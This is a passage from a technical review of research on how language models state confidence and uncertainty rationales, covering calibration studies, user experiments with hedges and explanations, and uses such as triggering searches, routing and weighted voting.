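A rationale and the confidence stated after it could share an earlier cause, even if the rationale seems to explain the confidence. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) gives evidence of this in Qwen3-4B. The study identifies internal features that lead the model to write hedging words, and finds through intervention that the same features are connected to its refusals and its numerical confidence. The model makes confident statements by default, and these features sometimes override that.

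*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small group of model components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting only the ten most important ones greatly improved calibration. Such components could keep a model's stated confidence high even after a rationale that gives good reasons for doubt.

Training may reduce this mismatch. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) finds that training a model to state its confidence changed the stated number much more for some responses than for others, and that these differences were related to the reasoning before the number. It concludes that the model learned to infer its uncertainty from the reasoning and did not simply learn a format. But the analysis measures how much the number changed, not whether it moved closer to the true probability of being correct.

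The same reasoning can also lead to different confidence ratings. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares several instructions for rating an answer from a finished chain of reasoning. The AUROC varied with the instruction even though the reasoning was identical. The text therefore limits the information available for the rating but doesn't determine the rating.

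A more direct test is to edit the reasoning and see whether the stated confidence changes. Yoon and colleagues did this by removing hedges and alternatives from a model's reasoning. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) used 21,500 multiple-choice questions and a regression to find phrases associated with high or low confidence in seven models. Surprisingly, "maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence, while phrases about checking for a mistake were associated with lower confidence.

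They then told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence, or, in a separate run, to use them. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | ECE, no instruction | ECE, phrases avoided | ECE, phrases used | Accuracy, no instruction | Accuracy, phrases avoided | Accuracy, phrases used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 51% | 55% | 50% |
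| GPT-oss | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 78% | 80% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 27% | 50% | 30% |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 66% | 65% | 25% |

Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the phrases affect confidence, but telling models to use them and telling models to avoid them both lowered ECE in five of the seven models. If the phrases simply made models more confident, the two instructions should have had opposite effects. Being given either instruction may have made the models more cautious or changed the rest of their reasoning. Large changes in accuracy make the results even harder to interpret.

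Their main measure of confidence was also the probability of the chosen option, not a number the model wrote. The phrases linked to the two kinds of confidence overlapped (correlations of 0.53 to 0.68 for phrases of up to four words), so the findings probably apply in part to stated confidence. However, they concern reasoning before the answer, not a rationale written after it.

Theron (2026) made the reverse edit in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, changing the number and observing the text that followed. Four models solved mathematics problems step by step and stated their confidence after each step. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the first mistake in each faulty solution, which gave 2,017 errors. At these errors, the models' average confidence that everything so far was correct was still between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or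 more at 9% of Llama's errors and at fewer than 2% of those of the other models.

Theron next replaced the confidence at the mistaken step with either 10% or 95% and let the models continue. The share of errors they went on to correct was 4 to 23 percentage points higher with 10%. The models could therefore act on a statement of doubt, but they rarely produced one when it was needed. None of them had been trained to state confidence, so a model trained with SaySelf or RLCR might detect more of its own errors.

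When the step was correct, the same edit did harm. A false confidence of 10% led models to abandon sound reasoning and lowered the share of problems they solved by up to 23 percentage points. If models respond to written doubts as they do to numbers, an uncertainty rationale that invents a rival answer could be worse than no rationale when the model continues working from its own text.

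## Do rationales help the people and systems that use them?

Xu and colleagues proposed three uses for SaySelf's rationales: showing users what to verify, triggering a search, and asking the user a clarifying question. Each use requires the rationale to provide information that the confidence number does not.

When a user decides whether to check an answer, the number and the text have different roles. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right, acting on a wrong answer costs L, and a check that always finds the truth costs c. Checking is worthwhile when

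(1 − p) × L > c

The confidence tells the user roughly how likely the answer is to be correct, and a rationale could reduce the work of checking it by showing where to look. A rationale that names irrelevant alternatives, as single-pass summaries often do, could add to that work instead.

### How explanations and hedges affect users

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, now several generations old, with an explanation of each answer, and estimated the chance that it was right. With ordinary explanations, their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own probabilities, which participants did not see, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78.

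In a second experiment, the prompts told the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, whatever their real confidence. The explanations came in three lengths. The shortest was a bare hedge of about nine words, and the longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Participants' estimates followed the hedges, but longer explanations also raised participants' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare hedges. Both figures are low partly because the hedges were unrelated to the models' real confidence.

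Some of the long explanations resemble uncertainty rationales. One accompanies a correct answer about two carts that collide and stick together. In it, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might not have the same velocity because they could be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. The model made up this reason for doubt because the prompt called for one. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to such text, but not how they would respond to rationales from a model trained to write them.

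Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates for which the hedge happened to match the model's probability. In this subset, participants' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their choices on the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions.

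Knowing that an answer is doubtful is little help to someone who has no better one. Participants were told not to look anything up for the trivia questions, so the experiment could not test whether a rationale helps people check answers. The matching also took place after the experiment, so no participant had a chance to learn to trust hedges by using a system whose hedges were consistently honest.

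Confidence scores have a similar limit. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which scores calibrated users' trust but did not improve their decisions, because users could not tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores. A rationale might help users tell them apart. If two answers both have 60% confidence, but one rationale includes a doubt that the user can rule out, the user has a reason to trust that answer more. Longer text did not help users tell right answers from wrong ones in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, but much of that text was argument for the answer.

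*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether these were right or wrong. In the preregistered experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies than when it was consistent or absent. A rationale that names a rival answer might have a similar effect, because it also shows the reader a conflict, but the experiment did not include rationales.

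Results for hedges and other uncertainty cues are mixed. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved users' trust, satisfaction or accuracy. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting uncertain words reduced reliance on wrong answers, but often slowed users down and did not reliably help them judge when to rely on the model. All these studies used hedges, scores, highlighting or ordinary explanations, not rationales from a model trained to write them.

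### How often the text contains the right answer

A list of alternatives is most useful when the first answer is wrong and the right one is on the list. The table sets the coverage that Kirchhof and colleagues found for Qwen2.5 72B on Natural Questions beside average times and lengths for 16 models on three datasets:

| Text | Contains the right answer | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 71.3% | 1.6 seconds | 105 characters |
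| Single-pass summary | 72.2% | 1.6 seconds | 195 characters |
| Single-pass summary after reasoning | 74.1% | 2.5 seconds | 303 characters |
| Summary of sampled answers | 76.0% | 3.7 seconds (10 samples), 4.5 seconds (20 samples) | 175 characters (10 samples), 219 characters (20 samples) |

A second measure, the overlap between the text and the reference answer, gave the same order, from 59.5% for plain answers to 65.6% for summaries of samples.

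These gains are small compared with the 28.7% of questions for which the plain answer was wrong. Summaries written after reasoning recovered a net 2.8 percentage points, or about one error in ten, and summaries of samples recovered 4.7 points, or about one in six. For most wrong answers, a user who checked only the listed alternatives would not find the right one. Text that lists more answers has more chances to include the right one, but the user then has to choose among them.

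### Searching when the model is unsure

Participants in the Steyvers experiment had no better answer than the model's first one, but a search can supply one. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (April 2026) trains two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to signal when to search.

The first version states a confidence after its answer and trains on RLCR's reward. The second version writes a special marker during its reasoning when a step seems unreliable. Its rewards are:

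| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is 3.5p with the marker and 5p − 2(1 − p) without it, so the marker gives a higher expected reward when p is below about 57%. A small classifier then uses the network's activations around the first marker to determine whether to search.

The test used 500 questions from each of five datasets. The model answered once, searched if the signal called for it, and then answered again with the retrieved text. The table gives the share of final answers that exactly matched the reference. DRAGIN is an earlier method for deciding when to search:

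| Method | Exact matches | Questions with a search |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, never searches | 25.9% | 0% |
| Untrained model, always searches | 28.4% | 100% |
| Untrained model, prompted for a confidence | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| Untrained model, prompted for a marker | 20.5% | 3.5% |
| DRAGIN | 32.7% | 76.8% |
| Trained to state a confidence | 41.6% | 48.1% |
| Trained to write a marker | 40.9% | 61.4% |

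The 41.6% is the paper's overall figure, but its scores for the five datasets average 43.6%, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.

Selective searching can improve accuracy as well as save time. On TriviaQA, always searching lowered the untrained model's score from 54.8% to 43.0%, presumably because irrelevant passages misled it.

Better-timed searches cannot explain all of the improvement. On Natural Questions, the untrained model scored 29.2% without searching, while the model trained to state a confidence scored 52.4% and searched on only 25% of questions. For searches alone to produce that gain, about 93% of them would have to turn a wrong answer into a right one, so training must also have improved the answers themselves or their format. In a separate test, the untrained model clearly marked its final answer in only 59% of responses, compared with almost 100% after marker training.

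That test also gives a rough estimate of how much searching helped. With no searches and more lenient scoring, the marker-trained model averaged 31% on the same five datasets, about ten points below its score with searches. A cleaner comparison would include the trained models with no searches and with the same number of searches on randomly chosen questions.

The marker was still a useful signal. Together with the classifier, it triggered a search on 576 of 653 wrong answers (88%), compared with 128 of 848 (15%) for the untrained model. But in another test, a classifier that read only the untrained model's activations caught 86% of that model's errors. A system that can read a model's activations may therefore not need the model to state its uncertainty in words.

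### Does the wording help a system?

A system can use a confidence or a marker to decide when to search, and it could also use a rationale to decide what to search for. In one example from the same paper, the question is where the founder of the National Women's Party was born. The model names Alice Paul, writes that it could not find her birthplace, and adds the marker. A system could use that sentence to search for Paul's birthplace instead of searching with the original question.

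There is no sign yet that this extra detail improves the results. The model that stated a single confidence scored at least as well overall as the marker model and used fewer searches. A direct test would search twice for each doubtful answer, once with the original question as the query and once with a query based on the rationale.

Some decisions don't require an explanation. *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* trains models to signal their confidence with special tokens, so that a system can send a question to another expert or fall back on a safe default. If a model expresses its uncertainty only in words, the system first has to convert them into a number. Tao and colleagues trained a small model to do this for hedged sentences. Its typical error was about 7 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 with a simple prompt. SaySelf avoids this step because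 its output already includes a number.

Neither a marker nor a rationale helps when the model is wrong but not uncertain. For example, when asked which sport has positions called driver, bucket, hole and point, the marker-trained model answered golf in a single step, with no marker, although the correct answer is water polo.

### Asking the user

In principle, the clearest reason to prefer a rationale to a number is that it can help a system decide when to ask a clarifying question. Suppose a user asks when Welwyn Garden City was established. A model might answer 1920 with 60% confidence because it does not know the date well, or because the user might mean 1948, when the place became a new town. A search could confirm the date, but only the user can clarify which event they meant. The confidence is 60% in both cases, so the system needs the rationale to choose between searching and asking.

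Kirchhof and colleagues suggest giving a model back its description of its possible answers so that it can reason about follow-up questions when a request is ambiguous, but they did not test this. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* also lists clarifying questions as a possible use of its signals, but its experiments cover only searches.

One of its examples shows how such a system could annoy users by wasting their time with a clarifying question. When asked when England last won the World Cup, the model correctly answers 1966, but adds the marker and writes that the date is unclear because England has not won since.

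SaySelf's training data may also make ambiguity hard to recognize. The pipeline compares each answer with a reference, so an answer that is correct under another reading of the question counts as wrong. GPT-4 could then describe the question's ambiguity as a gap in the model's knowledge, and the model would learn to do the same.

### Combining several responses

A system can also generate several responses and use their confidences to choose an answer. Damani and colleagues did this with RLCR, weighting each response's vote by its stated confidence. For the Howard Centre question, three responses might give 1948 with 30% confidence each, and two might give 1920 with 60% each. An ordinary vote would choose 1948 by three to two, but the weighted vote would choose 1920 by 1.2 to 0.9. On average over seven datasets, weighted voting was more accurate than ordinary voting or picking the most confident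 response. Because the vote uses only the answers and their stated confidences, rationales help only if they improve those confidences.

Averaging the confidences from several analyses of one answer helped RLCR only modestly, and the arithmetic explains why. For confidences qᵢ with average q̄, and an outcome y of 1 or 0,

average of (qᵢ − y)² = (q̄ − y)² + variance of the qᵢ

Averaging therefore improves the Brier score by exactly the variance of the confidences. If their standard deviation is 0.1, the score falls by 0.01. Except on harder questions, RLCR's confidences in the same answer varied little, so averaging could remove little variance.

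### What the extra text costs

RLCR's analysis adds about 136 tokens to a HotpotQA response (249 instead of 113) and about 121 on other datasets. Ten analyses of the same HotpotQA answer would add about 1,360 tokens. Damani and colleagues suggest leaving the analysis out when efficiency matters most, because the trained model keeps much of its improved calibration without it.

In tests by Kirchhof and colleagues, generating 20 samples and a summary took 4.5 seconds, almost three times as long as a plain answer. The difference in computation is probably larger, because the model writes 21 texts instead of one and can generate the samples in parallel, which saves time but not computation. For reasoning models, the average time rose from 2.0 to 8.6 seconds.

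A rationale of 136 tokens is roughly 100 words, which takes about 25 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A system could save users this time by showing the rationale only when confidence is low. But a model that writes its rationale before its confidence has to generate the text even if the user never sees it.
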